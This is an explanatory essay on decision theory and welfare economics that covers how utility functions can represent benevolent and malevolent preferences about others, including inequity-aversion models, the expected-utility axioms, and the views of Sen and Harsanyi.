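# Preferences about other beings' welfare: utility functions, compassion and malice

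## What is a preference about another being's welfare?

An other-regarding preference is a preference about what happens to beings other than the one who holds it. For example, a parent wants a child to recover from an illness, or a jilted lover hopes that the new couple will be miserable. Economists and philosophers contrast these with self-regarding preferences, which are about what happens to oneself. An other-regarding preference is benevolent if its holder wants another being to fare well, or not to suffer, and malevolent if its holder wants another to fare badly, or to suffer. In both cases, the holder wants this for its own sake, not as a means to something else.

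Preferences about another being's welfare raise two questions. The first is whether a single ranking, represented by a single set of numbers, can include both what people want for themselves and what they want for others. The second is whether an ethical theory that counts people's preferences should treat the wish that someone suffer the same way as the wish that someone not suffer. Both questions use vocabulary from decision theory, the study of how an agent's beliefs, desires and choices are related.

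### Utility functions

A preference here is a ranking of possible states of the world. A utility function assigns a number to each state, so that the agent prefers one state to another exactly when the first has the higher number. If only the order matters, any numbers that preserve it will do. Measuring *how much* an agent prefers one state to another requires more than an order, and the standard method uses lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) traces this method to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944.

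Suppose that Ben grows vegetables on a strip of land that belongs to his neighbour Anna, and that Anna, for Ben's sake, would like him to keep it. She ranks the whole garden first, half the garden second and no garden last. Now offer her a choice between half the garden for certain and a lottery over the whole garden and nothing. If she is indifferent when the lottery gives a 3/4 chance of the whole garden, then half the garden sits three quarters of the way up her scale. Call the worst outcome 0 and the best 1, and half the garden gets 0.75. (A scale running from 1 to 5 would serve equally well, with half the garden at 4. As with Celsius and Fahrenheit, the zero and the unit are a matter of convention.)

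Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved when this works. Their theorem has four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent who ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, ranks C at least as high as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
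- Independence: an agent who ranks B at least as high as A keeps that order when each becomes a prize in otherwise identical lotteries.

An agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four conditions if and only if some utility function represents the agent as maximising expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. The utility function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

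Critics have disputed each axiom, and some of their objections apply specifically to preferences about other beings. Completeness, for example, would require a rational person to be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as a doubtful case. Continuity rules out treating any outcome as infinitely bad. Many people think that no chance of death, however small, is worth $10, though the same people would cross a road to pick up a $10 bill. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* (2006) discusses a harder case, a person who would refuse one second of torture even in return for eternal bliss, and treats that aversion as extremely strong but finite.

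The economist Maurice Allais devised a well-known pair of choices in which people often violate independence. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. When a 66% chance of $2,400 is removed from both options, many of the same people switch and prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. No utility function can represent both preferences. Transitivity has the most practical defence, which is that someone who would swap A for B, B for C, and then pay to swap C back for A can lose money indefinitely through trades that each look acceptable.

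### Why utility is neither happiness nor self-interest

The word "utility" misleads because it has changed its meaning. Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick, the classical utilitarians, used it for pleasure or happiness. Contemporary decision theorists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains, mostly use it for a measure of preference: to say that an outcome has more utility for Anna is to say that Anna prefers it. The two can diverge. A monk may choose to fast for two weeks, and plenty of people say they would refuse a machine that gave them nothing but blissful experiences. (The agreement on this point is not total. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng argues that the modern quantity does measure Bentham's, once one allows for the limits of what people can perceive.)

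The axioms also don't require people to be selfish or decent. Someone can satisfy all four while preferring to give money to charity rather than spend it on lavish dinners, or preferring to die rather than let a child die. Anna would be just as coherent if she ranked "no garden" first because she hated Ben. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticizes designing AI systems simply to satisfy human preferences, partly because expected utility theory offers no test of which preferences are acceptable.

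The next section covers the dispute over whether one ranking is enough to describe a whole person. The economist Amartya Sen proposed three: one for narrow self-interest, one for self-interest that includes sympathy (the pain of watching someone else in pain), and one for commitments that may conflict with both.

### Four things Anna might want for Ben

"Anna wants things to go well for Ben" has at least four possible meanings, which imply different preferences as soon as Ben's situation gets a little complicated.

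Anna may want Ben to keep the garden even if he has grown tired of digging and would privately be glad to give it up, since she may think that gardening is good for him. Her preference is then paternalistic, meaning that it need not follow what the other person wants. A later section describes experiments on paternalistic preferences.

She may instead care about how Ben feels. Suppose Ben is in hospital, Anna's builders put a garage on the garden, and Ben dies without hearing of it. Anna got what she wanted if she wanted only that Ben not suffer over the garden, but not if she wanted him to keep it.

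Anna may instead want Ben to get whatever Ben wants. This preference is non-paternalistic, and it changes when his does. If Ben wanted to be rid of the garden, Anna would want that too, for his sake. In the hospital case this preference is not satisfied, because Ben wanted the garden and lost it, even though he never found out. *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem* (Barrett, 2025) gives a pure case. Barrett can want a friend's campaign for a local ordinance to succeed, for the friend's sake, while thinking the ordinance pointless.

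Finally, Anna may have views about what Ben should want. Perhaps she wishes he cared less about beans and more about his grandchildren. In Barrett's example, a child wants only to count blades of grass, and the parent wants the child to develop other desires. A preference about Ben's desires differs in kind from wanting him to get what he wants, which takes his desires as given. If Ben stops caring about the garden, losing it won't frustrate any of his preferences.

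Someone who hates Ben can have the reverse of any of these preferences. They may want the garden gone, or want Ben to be miserable, to be thwarted, or to long for things he can never have. These malevolent preferences diverge in the same cases as the benevolent ones. For example, if an enemy who wants Ben thwarted learns that Ben is sick of gardening, the enemy should want him to be stuck with the garden.

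Anna could want the garden to stay for Ben's sake, for her own (she likes the view from her kitchen), or for nobody's in particular. Barrett therefore argues that a desire has four parts: who has it, what it is for, how strong it is, and for whose sake the person has it. Barrett argues that the last part can't be reduced to means and ends, for example by treating Anna's "selfish" wish for the garden as really a wish for the view, because the difference remains even when nothing is wanted as a means. If a friend's child is in danger, you can want the child to be safe as an end in itself, and still want it for the child's sake, for the parent's, or for no one's. That seems right, so Anna's preference counts as benevolent towards Ben only if she wants the garden to stay for his sake.

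### The concern weight

The simplest way to put concern for another into a utility function is to add the other person's welfare to one's own, multiplied by some number:

U_A = u_A + c·u_B

Here u_A and u_B stand for Anna's and Ben's welfare, meaning how well each person's life goes for that person. U_A represents what Anna prefers overall. The number c is her concern weight for Ben. It is positive if she is benevolent towards him, zero if she is indifferent and negative if she is malevolent.

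Suppose Anna can do one of three things with a garden. If she leaves it alone, her welfare is 5 and Ben's is 8. If she builds a garage on it, her welfare is 7 and Ben's is 2. If she pays to have the land cleared and then does nothing with it, her welfare is 4 and Ben's is 2.

| Anna's concern weight | Keep the garden | Build the garage | Clear the land for nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| c = 0.5 | 5 + 4 = 9 | 7 + 1 = 8 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
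| c = 0 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| c = −0.5 | 5 − 4 = 1 | 7 − 1 = 6 | 4 − 1 = 3 |

Given a choice between the garden and the garage, Anna keeps the garden if c is 0.5 and builds the garage if c is 0 or −0.5. The garage gives her 2 more than the garden and Ben 6 less, so she keeps the garden only if c is above 2/6, or one third. This choice cannot distinguish indifference from malice, because Anna builds the garage in both cases. To tell them apart, we need a choice in which harming Ben also leaves Anna worse off. If her only options are to keep the garden or to clear the land for no gain, an indifferent Anna keeps the garden (5 against 4), and an Anna with c = −0.5 clears the land (3 against 1).

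In a footnote to *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined two parties to a contract who each maximise their own utility plus the other's utility multiplied by a "coefficient of effective sympathy". Edgeworth concluded that as the coefficients rise, the range of bargains the parties might strike narrows towards the one with the greatest total utility. Edgeworth was writing about sympathy, but the coefficient could also be negative, which would represent malice.

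The size of c depends on the units of welfare. If we double all the numbers for Ben's welfare, a weight of 0.25 produces the same choices as 0.5 did before. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem also gives no common unit for two people. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, two people could rank every option and every lottery identically while one finds the best option wonderful and the other finds it merely the least bad. So "Ben counts half as much as Anna" is a further judgement that Anna's choices alone cannot establish. But no change of unit turns a positive c into a negative one, which is part of why the moral question about benevolence and malevolence is about the sign of c.

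The weight c also excludes any effect of Ben's fate on Anna herself. If she would lie awake feeling guilty about the garage, that is already included in u_A. The weight measures the concern she would still have if she never learned what happened to Ben.

We also have to say what u_B stands for. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best*, sorts theories of welfare into three kinds: those that say a good life is a happy one, those that say it fulfils the person's desires, and those that say certain things are good for people whether or not they want them. These roughly match the first three things Anna might want for Ben, in a different order. Her wish that he had different desires has no obvious place in the formula, because it is about how u_B itself depends on what happens.

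### Parfit's stranger

If c is 0.5, Anna keeps the garden because she prefers it, 9 to 8, but her own welfare is 5 when it could have been 7. The formula therefore assumes that satisfying a person's preference is different from benefiting that person. On the theory of welfare that Parfit calls the Unrestricted Theory, they are the same, because what is best for someone is whatever best fulfils all of that person's desires.

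In Parfit's counterexample to the Unrestricted Theory, you meet a stranger who has a disease believed to be fatal, and you come to want very much that the stranger recover. You never meet again, and the stranger later recovers without your knowing it. The theory implies that the recovery makes your life go better, and Parfit finds this implausible enough to reject the theory. Barrett adds that the objection doesn't depend on your ignorance. Even if someone tells you the news, and you have wanted the recovery all along, the cure benefits the stranger rather than you. You may be pleased to hear about it, but that is a separate benefit. Barrett also cites Mark Overvold's argument that if getting what you want most always benefits you on balance, then a person who wants most of all to give away a fortune sacrifices nothing by doing so.

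A few philosophers accept these results. Most who want to keep a desire theory restrict it, but they disagree about how. Parfit describes a Success Theory, which counts only desires about one's own life. On this theory, an exile who wants her children to flourish is no worse off if an avalanche kills one of them without her knowledge. But if their lives fail because of mistakes she made in raising them, her life has gone worse, because she wanted to be a successful parent. Forrester (2023), in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, objects that the restriction doesn't address the source of the problem. An author may want nothing more than to see a manuscript published and read. That desire is about the author's own life, yet Forrester thinks it can raise the same problem as the desire that a stranger be cured. Barrett's alternative is to count only what people want for their own sake.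 This handles the stranger case well, since you want the stranger cured for the stranger's sake. It works less well if you want the stranger cured for *your* sake. Barrett replies that so odd a desire raises a different problem, about desires that seem not worth having.

Utilitarians who count preferences need an answer to this question, because it determines what they add up. If the garden stays and they add welfare, they would count 5 for Anna and 8 for Ben. If they add preference satisfaction as U_A measures it, they would count 9 for Anna, which includes half of Ben's welfare. Ben's welfare would then be counted once through Ben and again, at half weight, through Anna. If c were −0.5, half of Ben's welfare would be subtracted from Anna's total instead.

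Counting only desires about one's own life would exclude much of this, but not all the malice. Parfit imagines someone who, knowing all the alternatives, would most prefer a life of causing other people as much pain as possible without being caught. That desire is about the person's own life, so on the Success Theory such a life would be best for that person.

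## Can one utility function hold both self-interest and concern for others?

Economists usually give each person a utility function over that person's own consumption, so concern for others can look like something that needs a second function, or at least a special addition to the first. It needs neither. The axioms don't restrict what people care about, so if Anna's preferences over outcomes such as "Anna has a garage and Ben has no garden" satisfy them, a single function already reflects both what she wants for herself and what she wants for Ben. Simon, Saari and Keller (2020), in *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models*, call this construction straightforward for a single decision maker. (The next section covers what happens when several people care about one another at once, which is harder.)

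So whether Anna has a single utility function depends only on whether her preferences satisfy the axioms. But that function may not separate into a part about her and a part about Ben, which would make it hard to say how much of it is self-interest and how much is concern for him. Concern for others may also lead people to break the axioms, in which case they have no such function. The economists Amartya Sen and John Harsanyi both argued, in different ways, that a single ranking leaves out something important about a person even if it fits everything the person chooses.

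### When the function splits into two parts

The formula U_A = u_A + c·u_B is a sum of two terms, one for Anna's welfare and one for Ben's. Not every utility function has this form. The mathematician Peter Fishburn found the condition for it in 1965, in work that was not specifically about altruism. Simon applied Fishburn's result to concern for others in *On the existence of altruistic value and utility functions* (2016), and Mori uses it in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2026) to define which part of a person's preferences is self-regarding.

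Suppose Anna and Ben can each win $10 on the toss of one coin. In a "shared fate" lottery, both win on heads and neither wins on tails. In an "opposite fates" lottery, Anna wins on heads and Ben wins on tails. Each has a 50% chance of $10 in both lotteries, which differ only in whether they win together. Under Fishburn's condition, called mutual independence, Anna is indifferent between any two lotteries that give her the same chances and give everyone else the same chances.

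Write U(10, 0) for the utility Anna assigns to having $10 while Ben has nothing. Indifference between shared and opposite fates means that

½U(10, 10) + ½U(0, 0) = ½U(10, 0) + ½U(0, 10)

and therefore that

U(10, 10) − U(0, 10) = U(10, 0) − U(0, 0).

The left side is what winning $10 is worth to Anna if Ben has also won. The right side is what it is worth to her if he hasn't. If the two are equal for every pair of amounts, the value Anna puts on her own outcome never depends on Ben's, and her utility function is a sum:

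U_A = s(what happens to Anna) + o(what happens to Ben)

Fishburn proved that an expected-utility maximiser's utility function U_A can be written as the sum of a self-regarding part s and an other-regarding part o if and only if mutual independence holds. Once we fix the scale of U_A, s and o are unique except that we can move a constant from one to the other.

This is more general than a concern weight, because o is *Anna's* valuation of Ben's outcomes and Ben may not share it. She may want him to keep the garden when he is tired of digging. Or she may agree with him about which outcomes are better but take fewer risks for him than he would take himself, which Mori notes is common when people make health decisions for others. Writing o as c·u_B adds the assumption that Anna's ranking of lotteries over Ben's outcomes exactly matches the ranking by his welfare, or reverses it if c is negative.

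Mutual independence also allows some concern about fairness. If Ben has a sister, Anna can prefer that Ben and his sister win or lose together, as long as she doesn't care how her own outcome is correlated with theirs. Mori gives school choice as an example where the condition may fail, because a school's value to a student can depend on which other students attend.

Anna's preferences can also fail to determine the split if she has too few outcomes to rank. In the garden example, with a concern weight of 0.5, Anna assigns 9 to keeping the garden, 8 to building the garage and 5 to clearing the land for nothing. Ben has no garden under the last two options, so the difference of 3 between them must come from s. But no option gives Ben his garden while Anna has her garage, so her preferences don't determine how to divide the 9. Perhaps 5 of it is for herself and 4 for Ben, or perhaps all 9 is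 for herself because she loves the view. Anna would make the same choices among these options and lotteries over them either way, but s is higher for the garage than for the garden under the first split and lower under the second. Mori proves more generally that if feasible outcomes are sparse enough, several splits fit equally well and can disagree even about how a person ranks her own outcomes. To tell Anna's two possible splits apart, we would have to ask her about an option she doesn't have, such as a garage on some other piece of land.

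### Three ways to model a division of money

Most formal models of concern for others come from experiments in which people divide money, so they use dollars in place of welfare. Write x_A and x_B for what Anna and Ben receive. The simplest model is linear:

U_A = x_A + c·x_B

In their review of this literature, *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022) credit this formula to John Ledyard. It is the concern-weight formula again, so it satisfies mutual independence. But it oddly predicts all-or-nothing giving. If Anna has $10 to divide with Ben, each dollar she gives him lowers her utility by 1 and raises it by c, so she should keep everything if c is below 1 and give everything away if c is above 1. In experiments, gifts cluster at nothing and at half.

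Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 that people dislike inequality, and dislike it more when they are the ones with less:

U_A = x_A − α·max(x_B − x_A, 0) − β·max(x_A − x_B, 0)

α measures how much Anna minds each dollar by which she is behind, and β how much she minds each dollar by which she is ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β is at least 0, less than 1 and no greater than α. If β were above 1, Anna would prefer to throw money away when she was ahead. This model does better on gifts. While Anna is ahead, passing a dollar to Ben costs her one dollar and narrows the gap by two, so she passes money until they are even if β is above one half, and gives nothing if it is below.

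Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin's model of 2002 lets the weight on the other person's money differ according to who has more:

- if Anna has at least as much as Ben, U_A = (1 − ρ)·x_A + ρ·x_B
- if Anna has less than Ben, U_A = (1 − σ)·x_A + σ·x_B

For two people, the Fehr–Schmidt model is the special case in which ρ = β and σ = −α. *Distribution*, a chapter of an online textbook on behavioural economics, describes the kinds of people that other values represent. Someone with both weights positive is an altruist, and someone with both weights negative wants status and gains utility whenever the other person loses. With ρ = 1 and σ = 0, U_A is what the poorer person receives. With both weights at one half, Anna maximises their combined payoff.

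The table gives Anna's utility in each model for some divisions of $10, and for both of them getting nothing.

| Anna gets, Ben gets | Linear (c = 0.5) | Fehr–Schmidt (α = 0.8, β = 0.6) | Charness–Rabin (ρ = 0.6, σ = 0.2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10, $0 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| $5, $5 | 7.5 | 5 | 5 |
| $2, $8 | 6 | −2.8 | 3.2 |
| $0, $0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If Anna makes the division, the linear Anna keeps the whole $10 and the other two split it evenly. In the ultimatum game, Ben makes the division instead, and both get nothing if Anna refuses his offer. If he offers $2, the Fehr–Schmidt Anna refuses, because her utility is −2.8 if she accepts and 0 if she refuses. The other two accept. A Fehr–Schmidt responder refuses any offer below 10α/(1 + 2α) dollars, which is $2.50 when α is one half. A linear Anna would refuse only if c were negative. Capraro and colleagues report that explaining refusals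 by spite has a problem, because if enough people were spiteful enough to account for the refusals, proposers should be making much larger offers than they do.

*Distribution* gives a starker case in which a person with σ = −½ chooses between two outcomes. In the first, she gets $1 and the other player gets $5. In the second, she gets nothing and the other player gets $1. Her utilities are −1 and −½, so she chooses the second, giving up $1 to reduce the other player's payoff by $4.

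That is hard to tell apart from malice by the concern weight alone. The Fehr–Schmidt Anna in the table behaves as if c were 1.5 when she is ahead of Ben and about −0.44 when she is behind. But she wants a smaller gap, and Ben's loss is one way to get it. She doesn't want him to fare badly for its own sake, and she would prefer to close the gap by raising her own share if the cost were the same.

### Inequity aversion breaks the split but not the function

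The $10 coin toss tests whether these models satisfy mutual independence. The linear Anna is indifferent, as mutual independence requires, because shared fates (the average of 15 and 0) and opposite fates (the average of 10 and 5) are both worth 7.5 to her. For the Fehr–Schmidt Anna, shared fates are worth 5 (the average of 10 and 0) and opposite fates are worth −2 (the average of 4 and −8). For the Charness–Rabin Anna, they are worth 5 and 3 respectively. The last two Annas prefer to win or lose together with Ben, so neither has a utility function that splits into a part about herself and a part about him.

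In the Fehr–Schmidt model the difference between the two lotteries is 5(α + β), so envy alone (α > 0, β = 0) prevents the split. In the Charness–Rabin model the difference is 5(ρ − σ), so the split works only if Anna gives Ben's payoff the same weight whether she is ahead or behind. Concern with the gap between oneself and others doesn't always prevent the split. Someone who enjoys each dollar of a lead exactly as much as she minds each dollar of a deficit has the utility function x_A + k(x_A − x_B), which can be rewritten as the sum (1 + k)·x_A − k·x_B. Envy and inequity aversion prevent the split because the value to Anna of another dollar for Ben changes when he overtakes her.

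Each Anna in the table still has a single utility function, and she can maximise its expected value without breaking any axiom. But we can no longer identify part of that function as her self-interest. This is a problem for anyone who wants to remove the other-regarding part before adding people's utilities together, because an envious or inequity-averse person's function has no separate part to remove.

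### The parent with one treat

A more serious problem comes from an example that the economists Peter Diamond (in 1967) and Mark Machina (in 1989) made famous. A parent has two children and one treat that can't be divided. The parent is indifferent between giving it to the older child and the younger, but strictly prefers tossing a coin to either, because a toss gives both children a fair chance.

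If the parent's utility is 1 whichever child gets the treat, the expected utility of the toss is ½·1 + ½·1 = 1, which is no better than giving the treat to either child outright. If the parent slightly favours the older child, with utilities of 1 and 0.9, the toss has an expected utility of 0.95, which is worse than giving the older child the treat. An average can never exceed the larger of the two numbers, so no expected utility function over these two outcomes can rank the toss first. A preference for the toss violates the independence axiom, which implies that replacing a prize in a lottery with an equally good one makes no difference. Consider the case where the two outcomes are equally good, and a "lottery" that gives the younger child the treat on both heads and tails. Replacing the heads prize with a treat for the older child produces the fair toss, so independence requires the toss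 to be exactly as good as the original lottery.

The parent's preferences are still coherent in a broad sense, because a utility function can rank lotteries just as the parent does. One such function adds the square roots of each child's chance of getting the treat. Giving the treat to one child outright scores 1, and the coin toss scores about 1.41. But we can no longer find the value of a lottery by averaging the utilities of its outcomes, and without that averaging the numbers no longer measure *how much* the parent prefers one thing to another.

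The same conflict arises for people with a stake of their own. In *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*, Fudenberg and Levine (2012) consider someone who prefers getting $8 while another person gets $5 to an equal split of $7 each. Now suppose this choice matters only if a coin lands tails, and on heads the chooser gets $1,000 and the other person gets nothing. Many people would switch to the equal split because the other person does so badly on heads. Switching violates independence, since the heads prize is the same either way. Fudenberg and Levine show that five leading models of fairness, including those of Fehr and Schmidt and of Charness and Rabin, can't accommodate the switch if we extend them to lotteries by taking expected utilities.

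An alternative is to put each person's *expected* money into the formula. The Fehr–Schmidt Anna would then treat the opposite-fates toss as $5 each and assign it 5 instead of −2. She now cares about fair chances, but she no longer cares whether the two of them end up equal, because shared fates also give each of them an expected $5. Fudenberg and Levine call fairness in chances "ex ante" and fairness in results "ex post". Each way of extending the model captures only one of them.

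Nor can we keep ex post fairness together with a fixed attitude to one's own gambles. Fudenberg and Levine's proof takes only a few steps:

1. Suppose that Anna prefers shared fates to opposite fates. If Ben wins on heads, then, she would rather win on heads too.
2. Suppose also that her preferences over her own gambles ignore how they line up with Ben's. She must then still prefer winning on heads if Ben wins on tails.
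3. In that case she prefers opposite fates (she wins on heads, he wins on tails) to shared fates (both win on tails).
4. If she doesn't care which side of the coin is which, shared fates on tails are as good as shared fates on heads. So she prefers opposite fates to shared fates, which contradicts step 1.

So if Anna cares about ending up equal, she can't decide which gamble to take with her own money until she knows what Ben is getting and when. Expected utility permits this, and it isn't irrational. It is another case in which her self-interest can't be separated from her concern about Ben. She can also care about both kinds of fairness, for example by averaging the two versions of the Fehr–Schmidt formula. With equal weights, shared fates score 5 and opposite fates score 1.5, but she then violates independence as well.

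### Putting fairness into the outcome

Defenders of expected utility usually reply that we have described the outcomes in the parent's case badly. "The older child has the treat because the parent picked the older child" and "the older child has the treat after a fair toss" are different outcomes, and the parent cares about the difference. If the first has a utility of 1 and the second has a utility of 1.2, the toss is worth 1.2 whichever way the coin lands, so the parent prefers it without violating any axiom. *Social preferences and expected utility* (Ismail and Peeters, 2023) quotes a passage in which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler make a similar point about dividing money: we can't assume that someone who takes $90 and leaves another person $10 sees this as the same outcome as simply getting $90.

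For the parent this reply seems right to me as a description of the motive.

 The parent values the fair procedure itself and can say so. But the reply has costs.

One problem with describing outcomes more finely is that it can make almost any choices consistent with the independence axiom. Someone who makes the inconsistent pair of choices that Allais described could say that getting nothing when they could have had $2,400 for certain is a different outcome from simply getting nothing. If every apparent violation of independence justifies a finer description, the axiom no longer excludes any behaviour. So we need some separate reason to think that the person cares about the added feature, and there usually is one when that feature is fairness.

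Another problem is that the theorem requires preferences over lotteries that make no sense under the new descriptions. For example, the parent must rank an option that gives "the older child has the treat after a fair toss" for certain, with no toss. The new descriptions also make it harder to separate self from other. If Anna's outcome is "wins a fair toss against Ben", Ben's can only be "loses a fair toss against Anna". As in the garden case, many of the combinations needed to determine s and o are impossible. Redescription therefore preserves a single utility function, but often there is no longer a unique way to split it between self and other.

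Ismail and Peeters try to keep expected utility without changing the outcomes. They compare how Alice values her prospects in a game with Bob and when she faces only chance. The difference is her "social utility". In their example, Alice loses 1 unit of social utility whenever she and Bob have unequal expected payoffs. Alone, she values one option at 5 and another at 15. In the game, both options give unequal expected payoffs, so she values them at 4 and 14. An even mixture of the two would equalise expected payoffs, so it carries no social penalty. For Alice to maximise expected utility in the game, the mixture must be worth 9, the average of 4 and 14. It must then also be worth 9 to her when she is alone, although the average of 5 and 15 is 10. So Alice can satisfy the axioms in the game only if she violates them when alone, through a dislike of randomness that exactly offsets her preference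 for equal expected payoffs. This is consistent, but there is little reason to expect the two attitudes to offset each other exactly in real people. Ismail and Peeters prove that if Alice satisfies the axioms in both settings, she can't have any preference for more equal expected payoffs.

The remaining option is to give up independence. Gustafsson (2022) argues against this, claiming that violating any axiom of expected utility theory, not just transitivity, exposes an agent to money-losing trades like those described earlier. The parent's case suggests how this might happen. Suppose the coin lands in favour of the older child, and the younger child asks for another toss. The parent prefers a toss to handing over the treat, so it seems the parent should toss again, and even pay a little to do so, every time.

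The parent can answer that both children have already had their chance. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) supports this kind of answer: if people value prospects in themselves, and not only for their possible results, then arguments from sequences of choices don't show that those people are irrational. This seems persuasive for the parent, who does value the fair chance itself. But a parent who takes past chances into account is already using a richer description of the outcome than "the older child has the treat", so in practice this position differs little from redescription.

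### Giving that depends on more than the money

The models so far assume that Anna's utility depends only on how much money each person ends up with. Capraro and colleagues review experiments that count against this. In one, John List gave one player $10 and another $5, and let the first player give the second up to $5. About 70% gave something. List then added the option of taking $1 from the other player. Gifts no longer clustered at $2.50, and the most common choice was to give nothing, though only 20% took the dollar. Every division available in the first version was still available in the second, so no fixed function of the two amounts can explain why so many people stopped giving.

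In another experiment, some people paid $1 to avoid dividing $10 with someone else, leaving with $9 while the other person got nothing. A selfish person would have stayed and kept the $10, and an altruist would have stayed and given at least $1 away. The Fehr–Schmidt model doesn't explain the choice either, because leaving is worth 9(1 − β) and keeping the $10 is worth 10(1 − β), which is more for any β below 1. Choices also depend on wording. Responders in the ultimatum game refuse more often when refusing is called "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when it is called "reducing the proposer's payoff".

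A utility function of money alone cannot explain these results, but Capraro and colleagues say explicitly that maximising expected utility is not the problem. A function can still fit if its outcomes include what Anna did, what else she could have done and what people call her action. Such a function is far more complicated, and the worry about redescription applies to it with some force, since an economist who can add any feature of the situation after the fact can make the function fit any choice.

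James Andreoni introduced an older and less ad hoc addition, the "warm glow", in 1990. Suppose that Anna gives $20 to a fund for the village playground and cares only about her own consumption and the total in the fund. The government then taxes her $5 and puts it in the fund. If she cuts her gift to $15, her consumption and the fund's total are the same as before, and the model predicts that she will do so. Studies of actual giving found that private gifts don't fall dollar for dollar. Andreoni proposed that people also get something from the act of giving. Anna's utility then changes from U(x, G) to U(x, G, g), where x is her own consumption, G is the total in the fund and g is her own gift. A gift of $20 is no longer equivalent for her to a gift of $15 and a tax of $5, so she needn't cut her gift by the full $5.

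Warm glow complicates the utility function by adding an argument, but it leaves the axioms intact. Someone who gives *only* for the glow has no benevolent preference, because what she wants is to have been the one who gave. Her gifts may look the same as those of a person who cares about the children on the playground. The difference would show if somebody else offered to pay for the playground, since she would still want to be the one who paid.

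### Sen's sympathy and commitment

Sen's objection in *Rational Fools* (1977), which doesn't concern any particular axiom, begins with a distinction between two ways other people's fortunes can affect what someone does. Sympathy is concern for others that directly affects one's own welfare, as when knowing that someone is being tortured makes you ill. In Sen's initial definition, a person acts from commitment when she chooses something she believes will leave her worse off than an available alternative would. Anna acts from sympathy if she gives up the garage because guilt would keep her awake. She acts from commitment if she would sleep perfectly well but gives it up because she thinks it would be wrong to take the garden from Ben.

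Sen regarded action based on sympathy as "in an important sense egoistic", because Anna's own pleasure and pain motivate her. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen’s concept of sympathy*, points out that this applies only to sympathy as a motive. Sympathy can also be just a feeling, as when Anna is cheered by good news about Ben that she had nothing to do with. For her motive to be egoistic in this sense, Anna need only act in order to increase her welfare, not maximise it.

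Sen's initial definition of commitment leaves out a case. Keeping the garden might happen to be best for Anna too, although that isn't why she keeps it. Sen therefore widened the definition so that she also acts from commitment if she would have kept the garden even when she expected it not to be best for her. Peacock concludes that commitment is compatible with any effect on the agent's welfare, good or bad, and that the agent's reason for choosing defines it.

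If commitment only means accepting a loss of welfare for someone else's sake, a single utility function can represent it. The c·u_B term already lets Anna keep the garden when the garage would be better for her. Her own pain at Ben's loss belongs in u_A, so the formula also separates sympathy from concern that goes beyond it.

Sen also held that commitment involves choosing against one's preferences, and *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012) describes it as choosing an outcome that one doesn't subjectively prefer. Whether this is possible depends on what we mean by a preference. Anna can't choose against her preferences if they are whatever ranking best fits her choices, but she can if they are a ranking of what she wants. For instance, she might keep a promise that she wishes she had never made. We could add "Anna keeps her promise" to the outcome and give it some utility. A single function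 would then represent her choices, but we would be describing her as wanting something that she would say she did only because she had to.

Based on the evidence above, I think Sen's argument succeeds only in what it says about how many purposes one ranking can serve.

*Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces a passage in which Sen notes that economists expect a single preference ordering to reflect a person's interests, represent her welfare, summarise her idea of what should be done and describe her actual choices. Sen writes that a person with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". Anna's choice between the garage and the garden shows why one ordering can't do all of this. Her welfare is higher with the garage, but she chooses the garden. No function can rank each above the other, so a function that describes her choices doesn't describe her welfare.

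Sen himself proposed replacing the single ranking with "metarankings", which are rankings of rankings. A metaranking would take the three rankings mentioned earlier, as applied to Anna's three options for the garden, and order them by some standard, such as how moral they are. We can then describe Anna as preferring the garage but wishing she preferred the garden, a wish that a utility function over the three options can't represent.

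### Harsanyi's two sets of preferences

Harsanyi had reached a related view two decades earlier in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). In his account, each person has "subjective" preferences, which guide everyday choices, and "ethical" preferences, which express what the person thinks best from an impartial standpoint. To find her ethical preferences, Anna asks what she would choose if she had an equal chance of being put in anyone's place. She must imagine having each person's tastes as well as their circumstances, so she judges Ben's loss of the garden as a keen gardener would.

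Subjective preferences can include concern for others. The economist Kenneth Arrow had distinguished between people's "tastes", which concern only their own consumption, and their "values", which also include effects on others and ethical considerations. Harsanyi counted even Arrow's "values" as subjective preferences. For Harsanyi, ethical preferences are the impersonal ones, and a person can care a great deal about others without being impartial between them.

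A person's subjective and ethical preferences can conflict. Harsanyi's example is someone who morally disapproves of an unequal income distribution that benefits him, but still prefers it or even fights for it. Harsanyi thought this regrettable but perfectly possible. Suppose Anna's concern weight for Ben is 0.2. She subjectively prefers building the garage, which gives her a utility of 7.4 (7 + 0.2·2), to keeping the garden, which gives her 6.6 (5 + 0.2·8). But she ethically prefers the garden, because from the impartial standpoint, with an even chance of being Anna or Ben, it is worth 6.5 and the garage 4.5.

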